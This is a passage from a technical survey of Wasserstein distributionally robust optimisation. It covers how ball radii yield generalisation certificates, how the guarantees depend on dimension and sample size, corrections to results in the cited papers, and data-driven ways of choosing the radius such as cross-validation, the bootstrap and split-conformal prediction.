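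The right-hand side equals the worst-case loss if the loss attains its steepest slope at infinity, as convex Lipschitz losses on the whole space do. Otherwise the radius may have to grow. In a stock-ordering problem where demand cannot be negative, Gao multiplies the radius by the ratio of the larger unit cost to the smaller. For example, if a missing unit costs nine times as much as an unsold one, the radius is nine times as large.

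### How the dimension can return through τ

For a Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance 1, τ = 2 in every dimension. If eleven such coordinates have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is 6, so τ = 12 and the radius is about 2.4 times as large. In the extreme case where all d coordinates are copies of one another, τ = 2d and the radius grows like √d, which is still a far milder dependence on dimension than an exponent of 1/d.

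The statistician also has to know a value of τ. Gao quotes a general formula,

$$\tau\le\frac2a\Big(1+\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[\exp(a\|z\|^2)\big]\Big),$$

which requires only a bound on the tails. For eleven independent standard normal coordinates, the best choice of a gives about 38 instead of 2. With 10,000 samples this raises the radius from 0.024 to 0.107. In high dimensions the formula gives roughly 2d, so a statistician who relies on it pays for the dimension even when P does not require it.

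### The version for W2 balls

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the data has Lipschitz constant H. Moving a point a short distance then changes the loss by nearly the gradient times the displacement. Gao shows that over a $W_2$ ball the worst-case loss is the average loss plus ρ times the root mean squared gradient norm, up to an error of Hρ². Under $T_2(\tau)$, a fixed hypothesis therefore satisfies

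$$R(h)\le R_N(h)+\rho\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_z\ell_h(z)\|_*^2\big)^{1/2}+H\rho^2$$

with the same ρ as before. The gradient norm is never larger than the Lipschitz constant and can be much smaller. If a loss has slope L where 1 percent of the data lie and is flat elsewhere, the gradient norm is L/10.

It is also finite for squared error, which has no Lipschitz constant. For a fixed linear regression w, we can avoid the error term if the distance is a norm on features and label together. The smallest root mean squared error over the ball around P is then $\sqrt{R(w)}-\rho\|(w,-1)\|_*$, or zero if this is negative, so the theorem gives $\sqrt{R_N(w)}\ge\sqrt{R(w)}-\rho\|(w,-1)\|_*$. If we move the last term to the left and square both sides, the left side becomes the worst-case loss, which is therefore at least R(w).

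The formula needs the stronger assumption $T_2$. Suppose $z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the loss is $\sin^2(\pi z/2)$, which is 0 at $z=0$ and 1 at $z=1$, with zero gradient at both points. If the formula held without $T_2$, it would limit the gap between true and training loss to order $1/N$, but the gap is typically of order $1/\sqrt N$.

### When the data choose the hypothesis

For a finite class of m hypotheses, a union bound replaces log(1/δ) with log(m/δ) in the radius. For a class with k parameters, Gao covers the class with a grid, as in the argument for linear predictors, and gets a radius of order $\sqrt{k\log N/N}$ with a remainder of order 1/N for $W_1$.

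To avoid counting parameters, he turns to Rademacher complexity. The standard Rademacher bound adds the same error to every hypothesis, but the robust penalty, ρ times the Lipschitz constant, is small for flat losses and so may fail to cover that error. Localised Rademacher complexity measures only part of the class. Earlier versions mainly selected functions by their mean square, while Gao selects losses by their Lipschitz constant:

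$$\psi(r)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Rad}_N\big\{c\,\ell_h:\ h\in H,\ 0\le c\le1,\ c\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell_h)\le\sqrt r\big\}.$$

The function ψ must not decrease, and it may grow no faster than √r. Let $r_*$ be the positive solution of ψ(r) = r, and let γ bound all the Lipschitz constants. If P satisfies $T_1(\tau)$, then with probability at least $1-\lceil\log_2(\gamma\sqrt{\tau tN})\rceil e^{-t}$, every h in the class satisfies

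$$R(h)\le R_N(h)+\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell_h)+4r_*+\frac2N,\qquad \rho=2\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{N}}+\sqrt{4r_*+\frac2N}.$$

(Gao's statement puts γ inside the square root, but his proof has it outside.) When $r_*$ is of order 1/N, the radius is of order $1/\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors and the remainder is of order 1/N. The three-term split then gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt N$ on the excess risk as well.

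The proof sorts the losses into groups whose Lipschitz constants agree within a factor of two. In each group, the transport inequality keeps the largest gap close to its mean, and Rademacher complexity bounds that mean. The logarithm in the failure probability comes from the number of groups.

A second step scales down every loss whose Lipschitz constant exceeds a threshold $\sqrt{r_0}$, where $r_0\le4r_*+2/N$, until the constant equals the threshold. After the bound is scaled back up, the complexity term is proportional to the loss's original Lipschitz constant, so the penalty covers it. This does not work for losses with Lipschitz constants below the threshold, which are the only reason for the remainder. The certificate is therefore exact for every hypothesis whose Lipschitz constant exceeds $\sqrt{r_0}$, provided its loss attains its steepest slope at infinity, which is slightly more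 than the theorem states.

The radius now depends on the size of the class through $r_*$. For the class of all Lipschitz functions on the cube that vanish at one corner, with d at least 3, ψ(r) is of order $\sqrt r\,N^{-1/d}$. Then $r_*$ is of order $N^{-2/d}$ and the radius is of order $N^{-1/d}$, the same rate as when the ball must contain P.

### Linear classifiers

Gao's main worked class is linear prediction with a Lipschitz loss. Take logistic regression with fixed labels, Euclidean distance, features of norm at most 1 and weights of norm at most 10. Linear functions with $\|w\|\le\sqrt r$ have a Rademacher complexity of at most $\sqrt{r/N}$, so $r_*=1/N$. With τ = 2, his formula gives

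$$\rho=2\Big(\sqrt{\frac{2t}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac6N}\Big),\qquad\text{remainder}=\frac6N.$$

For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.115 and the remainder is 0.0006, for any number of features. A fitted w of norm 1 has a certificate 0.116 above its training loss. The standard Rademacher bound for the same class adds 0.32 to every training loss, so it is looser for this w but tighter for weights of norm above about 2.8.

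Gao notes that if the weights have norm at least c, increasing the radius by 6/(cN) absorbs the remainder. The radius does not have to grow at all for weights of norm above 0.024, by the argument about steep losses.

He calls the result dimension-independent, which is true for features of bounded norm. For unbounded features, his $r_*$ is at least their mean squared norm divided by N. With n independent standard normal features, this lower bound is n/N, so the radius is of order $\sqrt{n/N}$.

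The paper states the same bound for regression with fixed labels, where it is false. As in regularised regression, w = 0 has no penalty but its loss still varies with the label, and a remainder of 0.0006 is too small to cover that variation. The example checks the transport inequality only for the features, but the loss also depends on the label. Measuring distance on features and label together corrects the bound, with $\|(w,-1)\|$ replacing $\|w\|$.

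For $W_2$ balls and smooth losses, Gao proves a similar theorem whose remainder also contains $H\rho^2$. He applies the gradient penalty to a two-layer neural network with $m$ hidden units, where the radius is of order $\sqrt{m/N}$. He assumes smooth activations, orthonormal first-layer weights and a loss whose slope is bounded away from zero.

### Losses with kinks

The Hρ² term rules out losses such as the hinge loss, whose gradient jumps. *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (An and Gao, 2021) allows Lipschitz losses that are piecewise smooth. It also replaces the independence assumption with a transport inequality for the whole sample, which some Markov chains satisfy.

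For p > 1, the new remainder depends on how much of the data lies near a kink. Define

$$e(\rho)=\sup_{h\in H}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(0,\ \rho-\text{distance from }z\text{ to the nearest kink of }\ell_h)\big].$$

If the distance to the kink has density 1 on each side, then e(ρ) = ρ², which is of order 1/N for the usual radius. But if half the data lie exactly on a kink, e(ρ) is at least ρ/2, which is of the same order as the penalty.

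The remainder involves $e(c\rho)$ with $c=(pL/\eta)^{1/(p-1)}$, where L bounds the Lipschitz constants of the losses and η is the smallest average slope of any loss in the class (the root mean square when p = 2). For L/η = 2, c is 4 at p = 2, 9 at p = 1.5 and about 2,700 at p = 1.1. If η = 0, c is infinite, so the class cannot contain a constant loss.

Suppose p = 2, a quarter of the points have positive hinge loss, and the density near the kink is 1. The penalty is then Lρ/2, while the kinks contribute about 64Lρ² to the remainder. At a radius of 0.05, the penalty is 0.025L and the kinks contribute 0.16L. The remainder exceeds the penalty until the radius falls below 0.008. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* describes these results as coming "at the price of abstract approximating constants".

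For $W_1$, the difficulty is that a loss may not attain its steepest slope from every data point. An and Gao assume that enough points come close to it. If the shortfall in slope has a positive density at zero and the gradient is Lipschitz on each piece, their remainder is of order $N^{-2/3}$. The ratio of this remainder to a penalty of order $N^{-1/2}$ shrinks slowly, like $N^{-1/6}$, and $N^{-1/6}$ is 0.22 at 10,000 samples and 0.1 at a million.

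### A radius that does not shrink

Azizian and colleagues object that the error terms in both papers vanish only if the radius goes to zero. This matters little to a user who expects new data from P itself, because enlarging the ball cannot lower the worst-case loss. A bound proved at a small radius therefore still holds at a larger one, with the same small error term.

A user who expects the test distribution P′ to differ from P needs a radius at least as large as the shift, however many samples she has. Suppose the shift and the radius ρ are both 0.1 in $W_2$, the gradient norm is 1 and H = 5. The gradient approximation can be off by Hρ² = 0.05 for the loss under P′ and by another 0.05 for the certificate. Even with unlimited data, the theory guarantees only that the loss under P′ is at most the certificate plus 0.1, which is as large as the penalty. If the certificate is 0.30, the guarantee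 allows a loss of up to 0.40 after the shift.

The allowance comes from the method of proof. With enough data, a ball of radius slightly above 0.1 around the sample contains P′, which makes the certificate exact. But that argument reintroduces the curse of dimensionality, which Azizian and colleagues avoid by working directly with the worst-case loss.

The objection mostly does not apply to Gao's $W_1$ theorem. If the loss attains its steepest slope at infinity, the worst-case loss equals the training loss plus the radius times the Lipschitz constant, at every radius. A shift of size s raises the loss by at most s times the same constant. Adding s to the radius therefore extends the guarantee to P′, with the same remainder $4r_*+2/N$.

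An and Gao also prove bounds for a fixed radius ρ, including the case p = ∞, in which an adversary may move every point by up to ρ. These bounds compare the worst-case loss around the sample with the worst-case loss around P. The error again contains terms in ρ that more data cannot remove, which An and Gao accept because adversarial perturbations are usually tiny.

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, treat a fixed radius as the natural setting for adversarial training and a shrinking radius as a guard against overfitting. For bounded losses that are Lipschitz in the features, they bound the difference between the smallest worst-case loss around the sample and the smallest worst-case loss around P. Under suitable conditions, the bound goes to zero as N grows even if the radius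 stays fixed, but one of its two terms measures the complexity of the class.

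## Exact upper bounds for general losses, including neural networks

Gao's certificates for general losses leave a small remainder outside the radius. Azizian and colleagues later remove it for smooth losses and $W_2$ balls. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, by Tam Le and Jérôme Malick, extends the result to continuous losses and almost any transport cost. Its theorem covers neural networks with ReLU activations, which output max(0, t) and have a kink at zero. In both papers, the radius accounts for the whole sampling error, including the part due to the size of the class of losses.

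### Turning sampling error into radius

Let c(z, z′) be the cost of moving mass from z to z′, and let r be the budget, the largest average cost allowed. For a $W_1$ ball, c is the distance and r = ρ. For a $W_2$ ball, c is the squared distance and r = ρ². For the worst-case loss around a distribution D, the dual formula from the opening section then reads

$$V_r(h;D)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_D[\varphi_\lambda(h,z)]\big\},\qquad \varphi_\lambda(h,z)=\sup_{z'}\big[\ell_h(z')-\lambda c(z,z')\big].$$

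The certificate is $V_r(h;P_N)$. Both papers compare it with the worst-case loss around P, which is at least R(h) for any budget.

Suppose for the moment that the best multiplier λ is never below some floor $\lambda_{\rm low}>0$, for any hypothesis in the class. Define the largest sampling error per unit of λ as

$$a_N=\sup_{h\in H,\ \lambda\ge\lambda_{\rm low}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda(h,z)]-\mathbb{E}_{P_N}[\varphi_\lambda(h,z)]}{\lambda}.$$

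For every λ above the floor,

$$\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{P_N}[\varphi_\lambda]\ \ge\ \lambda(r-a_N)+\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda].$$

Minimising both sides over λ gives, whenever $r\ge a_N$,

$$V_r(h;P_N)\ \ge\ V_{r-a_N}(h;P)\ \ge\ R(h)\qquad\text{for every }h\in H.$$

So the only effect of replacing P by the sample is to reduce the budget by $a_N$. The multiplier is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the budget, so offsetting an error of e in an average takes e/λ of extra budget. The floor matters because if some hypothesis had a multiplier near zero, a larger ball would barely raise its worst-case loss, and no reasonable budget could offset the sampling error.

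The supremum defining $a_N$ runs over infinitely many hypotheses and an unbounded range of λ. Substituting μ = 1/λ makes the range bounded, since μ lies between 0 and $1/\lambda_{\rm low}$, and gives $\varphi_\lambda/\lambda=\sup_{z'}[\mu\,\ell_h(z')-c(z,z')]$. To handle the hypotheses, both papers use a standard uniform concentration inequality, so $a_N$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$ with a constant that depends on the hypothesis class.

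### The critical radius

The multiplier is zero once the ball is so large that the adversary can move all the data to the worst point. Le and Malick define the critical radius, in cost units, as the smallest budget at which this happens for some hypothesis:

$$r_{\rm crit}=\inf_{h\in H}\ \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\min\big\{c(z,z'):\ z'\text{ maximises }\ell_h\big\}\Big].$$

At any larger budget, at least one hypothesis has a worst-case loss around P equal to its maximum loss.

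Estimating a mean shows how this works. Let z be uniform on [0, 1], let the sample space be the same interval, and take the loss (z − θ)² with θ between 0 and 1 and squared distance as the cost. For θ = 1/2 both endpoints maximise the loss, and the average squared distance to the nearer one is 1/12. Every other θ needs a budget of at least 1/3, so $r_{\rm crit}=1/12$, which is a $W_2$ distance of 0.289. Below that distance, the worst-case loss of θ = 1/2 around P works out as

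$$\frac1{12}+\frac{\rho}{\sqrt3}.$$

It starts at the true loss of 0.083 and reaches the maximum of 0.25 exactly at ρ = 0.289.

To prove that a positive lower bound exists, Le and Malick show that as λ shrinks to zero, the average transport cost of the adversary's best moves tends to at least $r_{\rm crit}$, uniformly over the class. Hence there is some $\lambda_{\rm low} > 0$ such that the average cost is at least $r_{\rm crit}/4$ at every λ up to $2\lambda_{\rm low}$. Because the proof is by contradiction and uses compactness, it does not give a value for $\lambda_{\rm low}$.

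The floor must also hold for the sample. The dual objective is convex in λ, so if it is no higher at $2\lambda_{\rm low}$ than at $\lambda_{\rm low}$, a minimiser lies at or above $\lambda_{\rm low}$. Sampling error can change the slope between these two points by at most $\beta/\sqrt N$, for a constant β given below. With $a_N\le\alpha/\sqrt N$, the whole argument works for budgets in the interval

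$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N}\ <\ r\ \le\ \frac{r_{\rm crit}}4-\frac{\beta}{\sqrt N}.$$

A statistician may still use a budget above this interval, since enlarging the ball never lowers the worst-case loss. The upper end therefore only restricts the sample size, which must satisfy $N>16(\alpha+\beta)^2/r_{\rm crit}^2$ for the interval to contain at least one budget.

### Complexity as a minimum radius

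Let F be the class of losses, $\|F\|$ the largest absolute value of any loss, and $\mathcal N(t)$ the largest number of losses in F that pairwise differ by at least t somewhere. Dudley's entropy integral is

$$\mathcal I=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\log\mathcal N(t)}\;dt.$$

It is zero for a single hypothesis and √log m for m losses that pairwise differ by exactly 1, or about 3.7 for a million of them. For a class with k bounded parameters it grows like √k. Le and Malick's constants are

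$$\alpha=48\Big(\|F\|+\frac1{\lambda_{\rm low}}\Big)\Big(\mathcal I+\frac2{\lambda_{\rm low}}\Big)+\frac{2\|F\|}{\lambda_{\rm low}}\sqrt{2\log\tfrac2\delta},$$

$$\beta=\frac{96\,\mathcal I}{\lambda_{\rm low}}+\frac{4\|F\|}{\lambda_{\rm low}}\sqrt{2\log\tfrac4\delta}.$$

The upper bound is exact because nothing is added to the worst-case loss. The entropy integral, a standard measure of complexity that appears in the error term in ERM theory, instead sets the smallest radius for which the theorem holds.

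If $\|F\|$, $\mathcal I$, $\lambda_{\rm low}$ and $r_{\rm crit}$ all equal 1 and δ = 0.05, then α is about 293, β is about 108, and the theorem requires about 2.6 million samples. For a network with a million parameters, $\mathcal I$ might be around 1,000. If the other quantities stay at 1, the requirement rises to about 590 billion samples.

We can compute every constant in the mean-estimation example. The multiplier is smallest for θ = 1/2 and equals 2 at a quarter of the critical budget, so $\lambda_{\rm low}=1$. The largest loss is 1 and $\mathcal I$ is at most about 1.35. Because the critical radius is only 1/12, the theorem requires about 500 million samples to certify this one-parameter class. At that sample size, the smallest $W_2$ radius it allows is 0.12, while the central limit theorem gives a sufficient radius of about 0.00001 for θ = 1/2 alone.

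Some of this slack is easy to remove. As printed, α depends on the unit of the loss, although the certificate's validity does not. Stating the losses in cents instead of dollars would raise 293 to about 480,000, because Le and Malick give changes in μ and changes in the loss equal weight when they measure the size of the combined class. Azizian and colleagues weight the two so that the units cancel, which reduces 293 to about 111 and 2.6 million samples to about 760,000.

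Both papers also use a lemma that is incorrect as stated, that the entropy integral of a product of two sets is at most the sum of their separate integrals. It fails for two sets that each consist of two points at distance 1, where the product's integral is 2.01 and the sum is 1.67. The lemma is true with an extra factor of at most four, so correcting it changes the constants but not the rate.

The entropy integral for the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions on a cube is infinite in two or more dimensions, so the theorem does not apply. Le and Malick write that it is unclear whether such nonparametric classes could have a dimension-free guarantee. For $W_1$ balls, this class cannot have one, as the nearest-sample function used earlier shows. That function's worst-case loss is at most ρ, but its true mean for uniform data is of order $N^{-1/d}$, so the radius must be at least of that order.

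### Cost units and distance units

Le and Malick say their radius, the budget r, scales like $1/\sqrt N$, and they compare it with the same rate in earlier work. If the cost is distance, r is a $W_1$ radius and the comparison is fair. If the cost is squared distance, the $W_2$ radius is √r, which scales like $N^{-1/4}$. At N = 100 million, $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.0001 and $N^{-1/4}$ is 0.01.

They say that their illustration for linear models, which uses squared distance, recovers the estimates of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues and so shows that their own approach is tight. However, their radius is a squared distance, while the earlier one is a $W_1$ distance.

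Azizian and colleagues get a $W_2$ radius of order $1/\sqrt N$. Their radius ρ is a distance, since they bound $W_2^2$ by ρ². They define $W_2$ with half the squared distance, which changes their radii only by a factor of √2.

The difference comes from the floor on the multiplier. In the mean-estimation example, the multiplier for θ = 1/2 is 0.289/ρ, so it grows as the ball shrinks. If the sampling error of the averages is e, the proof reduces the budget by about eρ/0.289, which is less than the full budget ρ² when ρ exceeds 3.5e. With a constant floor of 1, the reduction is e, so ρ must exceed √e. For e = 0.0001, ρ must exceed 0.00035 with the growing multiplier and 0.01 with the constant floor.

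Azizian and colleagues prove that the multiplier grows this way for every loss in the class when the radius is small. They assume that the losses are twice differentiable with Lipschitz gradients, and that the root mean squared gradient of every loss is at least some G > 0. Moving the data a short distance ρ can then raise the expected loss by about Gρ or more. In terms of the budget r = ρ², Gρ is G√r, which has slope G/(2ρ). They show that the multiplier for the sample is at least G/(16ρ) with high probability.

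| | Azizian and colleagues | Le and Malick |
|---|---|---|
| Transport cost | Squared Euclidean distance | Any continuous cost |
| Losses | Smooth, with average gradient bounded away from zero | Continuous |
| Floor on the multiplier | Grows like 1/ρ for small ρ | One constant for all radii |
| Smallest $W_1$ radius | Not covered | Order $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Smallest $W_2$ radius | Order $N^{-1/2}$ | Order $N^{-1/4}$ |

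Without an assumption about the gradient, the best possible rate for the $W_2$ radius is $N^{-1/4}$. In the example that ruled out Gao's gradient formula, z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the loss sin²(πz/2) has zero gradient at both values. Moving a point away from 0 raises its loss by at most 2.47 times the squared distance, so a budget of r for the average squared distance adds at most 2.47r to the training loss. The training loss falls below the true loss by more than $0.82/\sqrt N$ in about 5 percent of samples. A 95 percent certificate therefore needs $r\ge0.33/\sqrt N$, or a $W_2$ radius of at least 0.058 when N = 10,000. Le and Malick's theorem covers this example, so no theorem under their assumptions could have a better rate.

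The example gives no reason to expect the slower $N^{-1/4}$ rate for a ReLU network whose losses all have a clearly positive average slope. For such a network, that rate may come only from using one floor for every radius.

The faster rate also has very large constants. Suppose the gradients, their Lipschitz constant, the largest loss and the entropy integral are all 1, and δ = 0.05. The explicit conditions in Azizian and colleagues' appendix for the 1/ρ growth then require about $3\times10^{15}$ samples.

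The rates carry over to the excess risk. Both papers bound the worst-case loss from above by exchanging P and $P_N$ in the proof. Combined with the three-term split of Zeng and Lam, Azizian and colleagues' version gives an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt N$ at the smallest radius. Le and Malick's version for squared distance gives at most

$$L^*\sqrt{r+\alpha/\sqrt N},$$

where $L^*$ is the Lipschitz constant of the best hypothesis's loss. This is of order $N^{-1/4}$. With all their constants equal to 1, both of their theorems first apply at about 5.5 million samples, and the excess-risk bound is then $0.5L^*$.

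### Which networks the theorems cover

Azizian and colleagues cover networks with smooth activations, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and say that non-smooth ones would need further work. For radii up to half the critical radius, they also need to assume that the loss at any point far from every maximiser is below the maximum by at least a margin that is the same for all hypotheses.

Even mean estimation violates this assumption. For θ slightly below 1/2, the only maximiser is z = 1, but z = 0 has almost the same loss. When θ reaches 1/2, the set of maximisers jumps from one endpoint to both. Le and Malick prove that the assumption amounts to requiring that no such jump occurs anywhere in the class. A second theorem by Azizian and colleagues drops the assumption, but it holds only for radii below an unspecified positive constant.

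Le and Malick drop the assumptions about smoothness and maximisers. They cover ReLU activations, max-pooling, k-means clustering, and mixed numerical and categorical data. They still assume that the sample space and the class are compact, the entropy integral is finite, and the critical radius is positive.

If a class contains a constant loss, every point maximises that loss and the critical radius is zero. Le and Malick consider this case unrealistic because no realistic predictor fits the true distribution perfectly. But a network can have a constant loss without fitting anything. If a classifier with K classes has zero weights and biases in its last layer, it gives every class probability 1/K, and its cross-entropy loss is log K for every input and label. The theorem therefore does not cover a parameter set that includes this network, such as a ball around zero. Azizian and colleagues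 also exclude such sets, since the gradient of this network's loss is zero.

The parameter set must stay compact, so the statistician has to remove a neighbourhood of that network, not just the network itself. The flattest network that remains can determine the floor for the class. The lower bound b on the weights of linear classifiers played the same role. For logistic regression, Le and Malick's lower bound on the floor falls exponentially with the squared norm of the largest allowed weights.

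Le and Malick acknowledge that Gaussian or heavy-tailed data require truncation, and that sharper constants would have to use the structure of particular models or the small set of solutions that the training procedure selects. Their theorem does not give a value for $\lambda_{\rm low}$, so nobody can compute the prescribed radius from it for a general network. Both papers leave the practical choice of radius to future work.

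### Entropic regularisation

Some algorithms replace the supremum in the dual by a smooth approximation:

$$\varepsilon\log\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\pi(\cdot|z)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell_h(z')-\lambda c(z,z')}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Here π(·|z) is a reference distribution, for example Gaussian noise around z. This corresponds to penalising the adversary's transport plan by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference plan.

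Azizian and colleagues prove the first generalisation guarantee for such estimators. They let ε and the standard deviation of the noise shrink in proportion to ρ, and no longer need the assumptions about gradients and maximisers. But the guarantee bounds the expected loss after adding the noise to a new data point, which can be lower than the true loss.

Le and Malick allow any reference distribution and a second penalty inside the constraint. Their budget must exceed the average transport cost of the noise, so it cannot shrink to zero while the noise stays fixed. They do give a formula for the floor for these estimators, and the floor shrinks like $e^{-2\|F\|/\varepsilon}$. Their statement omits the 2, but the proof has it. For $\|F\|=1$ and ε = 0.1, this factor is about $2\times10^{-9}$.

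### Guarantees under distribution shift

The comparison with the worst-case loss around P gives more than a bound on R(h). In Azizian and colleagues' theorem, there is a $\rho_N$ of order $1/\sqrt N$ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certificate of every hypothesis is at least its expected loss under every distribution P′ with

$$W_2(P,P')^2\le\rho(\rho-\rho_N).$$

If $\rho_N=0.02$, a radius of 0.111 covers every shift of up to 0.1. A certificate of 0.30 then means that the expected loss after the shift is at most 0.30. Gao's theory for $W_2$ balls allowed a loss of up to 0.40 in the previous section's example. Le and Malick's guarantee covers every P′ whose transport cost from P is at most $r-\alpha/\sqrt N$.

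These guarantees hold only for radii within the admissible interval. A larger radius keeps the certificate valid for P, but the proof does not cover larger shifts. In both papers, the upper limit under $W_2$, in distance units, is about half the critical radius. For mean estimation, this limit is 0.144. Le and Malick note that any other fraction below one would also work but would change the floor.

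A certificate does not show whether a robust model does well on the new distribution compared with other models. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, study this question for $W_1$ balls with a radius that need not shrink. Let s be the shift $W_1(P,P')$, let R′ be the expected loss under P′, let L bound the Lipschitz constants of all the losses, and let $h^*$ be the best hypothesis under P. With high probability,

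$$R'(\hat h_{\rm rob})-\min_{h\in H}R'(h)\ \le\ L\max(s-\rho,0)+\big[V_\rho(h^*;P)-R(h^*)\big]+\big[R(h^*)-\min_{h\in H}R'(h)\big]+\text{error of order }\tfrac1{\sqrt N}.$$

The first term is L times the distance from P′ to the ball around P, which for $W_1$ on a convex space is max(s − ρ, 0). The second term is what robustness adds to the bound, and it is at most ρ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss of $h^*$. That constant is at most L, so the bound never gets worse as the radius ρ increases to s, and never improves beyond that. If L = 10, the loss of $h^*$ has Lipschitz constant 1 and the shift s is 0.1, then raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 reduces the sum of the first two terms from 1 to at most 0.1.

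The third term depends on neither the radius nor the sample size. If the best achievable loss is 0.30 under P and 0.10 under P′, this term adds 0.20 to the bound. The statistical error does not depend on the radius either. In the corresponding bound for ERM, it contains an entropy integral like Dudley's. So the theorem needs no minimum radius, but complexity again adds to the error.

A smaller bound also does not mean that the robust model is better. In Li and colleagues' example, the loss is |1 − xz| for a decision x between 0 and 1, and z equals 1 throughout the training data. ERM chooses x = 1, and so does the robust estimator for every radius below 1. If z moves to 1.2, both have a loss of 0.2, although x = 1/1.2 would have zero loss.

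## Radii chosen from data, and what experiments show

Most of the radii in the theorems depend on quantities that statisticians cannot compute, such as the constants in Fournier and Guillin's inequality or the lower bound on Le and Malick's multiplier. In practice, statisticians try several radii on their data and keep one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe three ways of doing this and test them on a simulated portfolio.

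### Holdout, cross-validation and the bootstrap

In the holdout method, the statistician sets aside part of the sample, say 20 percent, for validation. She fits the robust estimator to the rest at each candidate radius and keeps the radius whose model has the smallest average loss on the validation points. In k-fold cross-validation, she splits the sample into k parts and runs the holdout method k times, with a different part for validation each time. She averages the k selected radii and refits the estimator to the whole sample at that average.

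Both methods are used to find a model with a small true loss, whereas the bootstrap is used to find a valid certificate. The statistician draws N points from the sample with replacement, which leaves out about 37 percent of the original points. At each candidate radius, she fits the estimator to the draw and compares its worst-case loss with its average loss on the points left out. After many draws, she takes the smallest radius at which the worst-case loss exceeded the average loss in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the draws.

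Choosing the radius by holdout has a simple guarantee that doesn't rely on Wasserstein theory. The fitted models don't depend on the validation points, and there are finitely many of them, so Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound apply. With 28 candidate radii, 2,000 validation points and losses between 0 and 1, the true loss of the selected model is at most its validation loss plus 0.040, with probability at least 1 − δ = 0.95. This holds in any dimension and for any hypothesis class.

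The worst-case loss at the selected radius has no such guarantee, because the radius was chosen for a different purpose. It is still a valid certificate if the radius is at least as large as one that a theorem prescribes.

Cross-validation lacks even the holdout guarantee, because the final fit uses all the data and leaves no unused points to test it on. The bootstrap can be used to choose a radius for which the certificate holds, but only approximately, because it uses the sample in place of P.

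### A portfolio of ten assets

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated an investor who spreads her money over ten assets without short selling. She minimises the expected loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20 percent of losses. The return of asset i is the sum of a common factor, with mean zero and standard deviation 2 percent, and an independent normal term, with mean 3i percent and standard deviation 2.5i percent. They ran 200 simulations for each sample size, and the sizes included 30, 300 and 3,000.

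The effect of the radius is easy to see from the closed form for Lipschitz losses. A fall of one unit in the portfolio's return can raise the loss by up to 1 + 10/0.2 = 51. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the ten returns, the worst-case objective is therefore

$$\text{training objective}+51\,\rho\,\max_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the share of asset i. A large radius pushes the investor towards equal shares, which make the largest share as small as possible. By direct calculation, equal shares have a true objective of about −1.07, and the best portfolio has about −1.35 (lower is better). So too much robustness is costly here.

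At all three sample sizes, the true objective of the robust portfolio improved as the radius grew to a critical value, then got worse. The certificate's reliability, the share of simulations in which the certificate was at least as large as the true objective, rose sharply towards 1 near the same radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn saw this in all their simulations but could not prove it.

Robust portfolios with a radius chosen by holdout tended to outperform ERM portfolios. Choosing the radius by fivefold cross-validation instead improved performance slightly further and made the certificates considerably more reliable. But a radius chosen for performance can still give an unreliable certificate, even if the investor could choose it knowing P exactly.

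When the radius was chosen using 50 bootstrap draws, the Wasserstein certificate was noticeably more reliable than its targets of 90 and 75 percent. The suggested explanation is that the draws overlap. Adding a constant chosen by the bootstrap to the ERM objective gave a simpler certificate that matched its targets closely. An investor who wants only a certificate may therefore not need a Wasserstein ball, although the ball also improved the portfolio.

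The radii selected by holdout, cross-validation and the bootstrap all shrank at roughly the square-root rate, and so did the radius that actually performed best. This agrees with the experiment on linear classifiers by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues mentioned earlier. The difference from the slow rate is large enough to see in a simulation, because going from 30 to 3,000 samples divides $1/\sqrt N$ by ten but reduces $N^{-1/10}$ by only 37 percent.

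### Bounding a probability

The same study estimates the probability that the chosen portfolio beats all three of the riskiest assets. The largest and smallest values of this probability over the distributions in the ball give upper and lower bounds. If the ball contains P, both bounds hold even though the portfolio was fitted to the same data.

Here the cross-validated radii shrank faster than in the portfolio problem. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conjecture that this is because there is no decision to optimize, so the radius has to compensate only for noise, not for the optimizer's curse.

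The jump in the loss may matter more. Suppose the distance from a data point to the edge of the event has density f just outside it. Moving every point within distance t into the event raises its probability by about ft, at a transport cost of about ft²/2. A radius of ρ therefore raises the probability by about $\sqrt{2f\rho}$. To offset a sampling error of $c/\sqrt N$, the radius only has to be

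$$\rho=\frac{c^2}{2fN},$$

which is of order 1/N. For a Lipschitz loss the gain is at most proportional to ρ, so the same sampling error requires a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$.

### Split-conformal radii

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, uses models to predict both the centre and the radius of the ball. One model supplies the distribution at the centre, which need not be the empirical distribution. Another predicts the radius from features of the data set, such as its size and volatility. A split-conformal correction then adjusts the predicted radius so that the ball contains P with a stated probability.

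The correction needs a collection of past tasks, each with its own data set and a known distance between its true distribution and the centre of its ball.

1. Fit the radius model on some of the tasks.
2. On T other tasks, subtract the predicted radius from the actual distance.
3. Sort these T errors and take the one in position ⌈(T + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.
4. Add this error to the predicted radius for the new task, and replace a negative result with zero.

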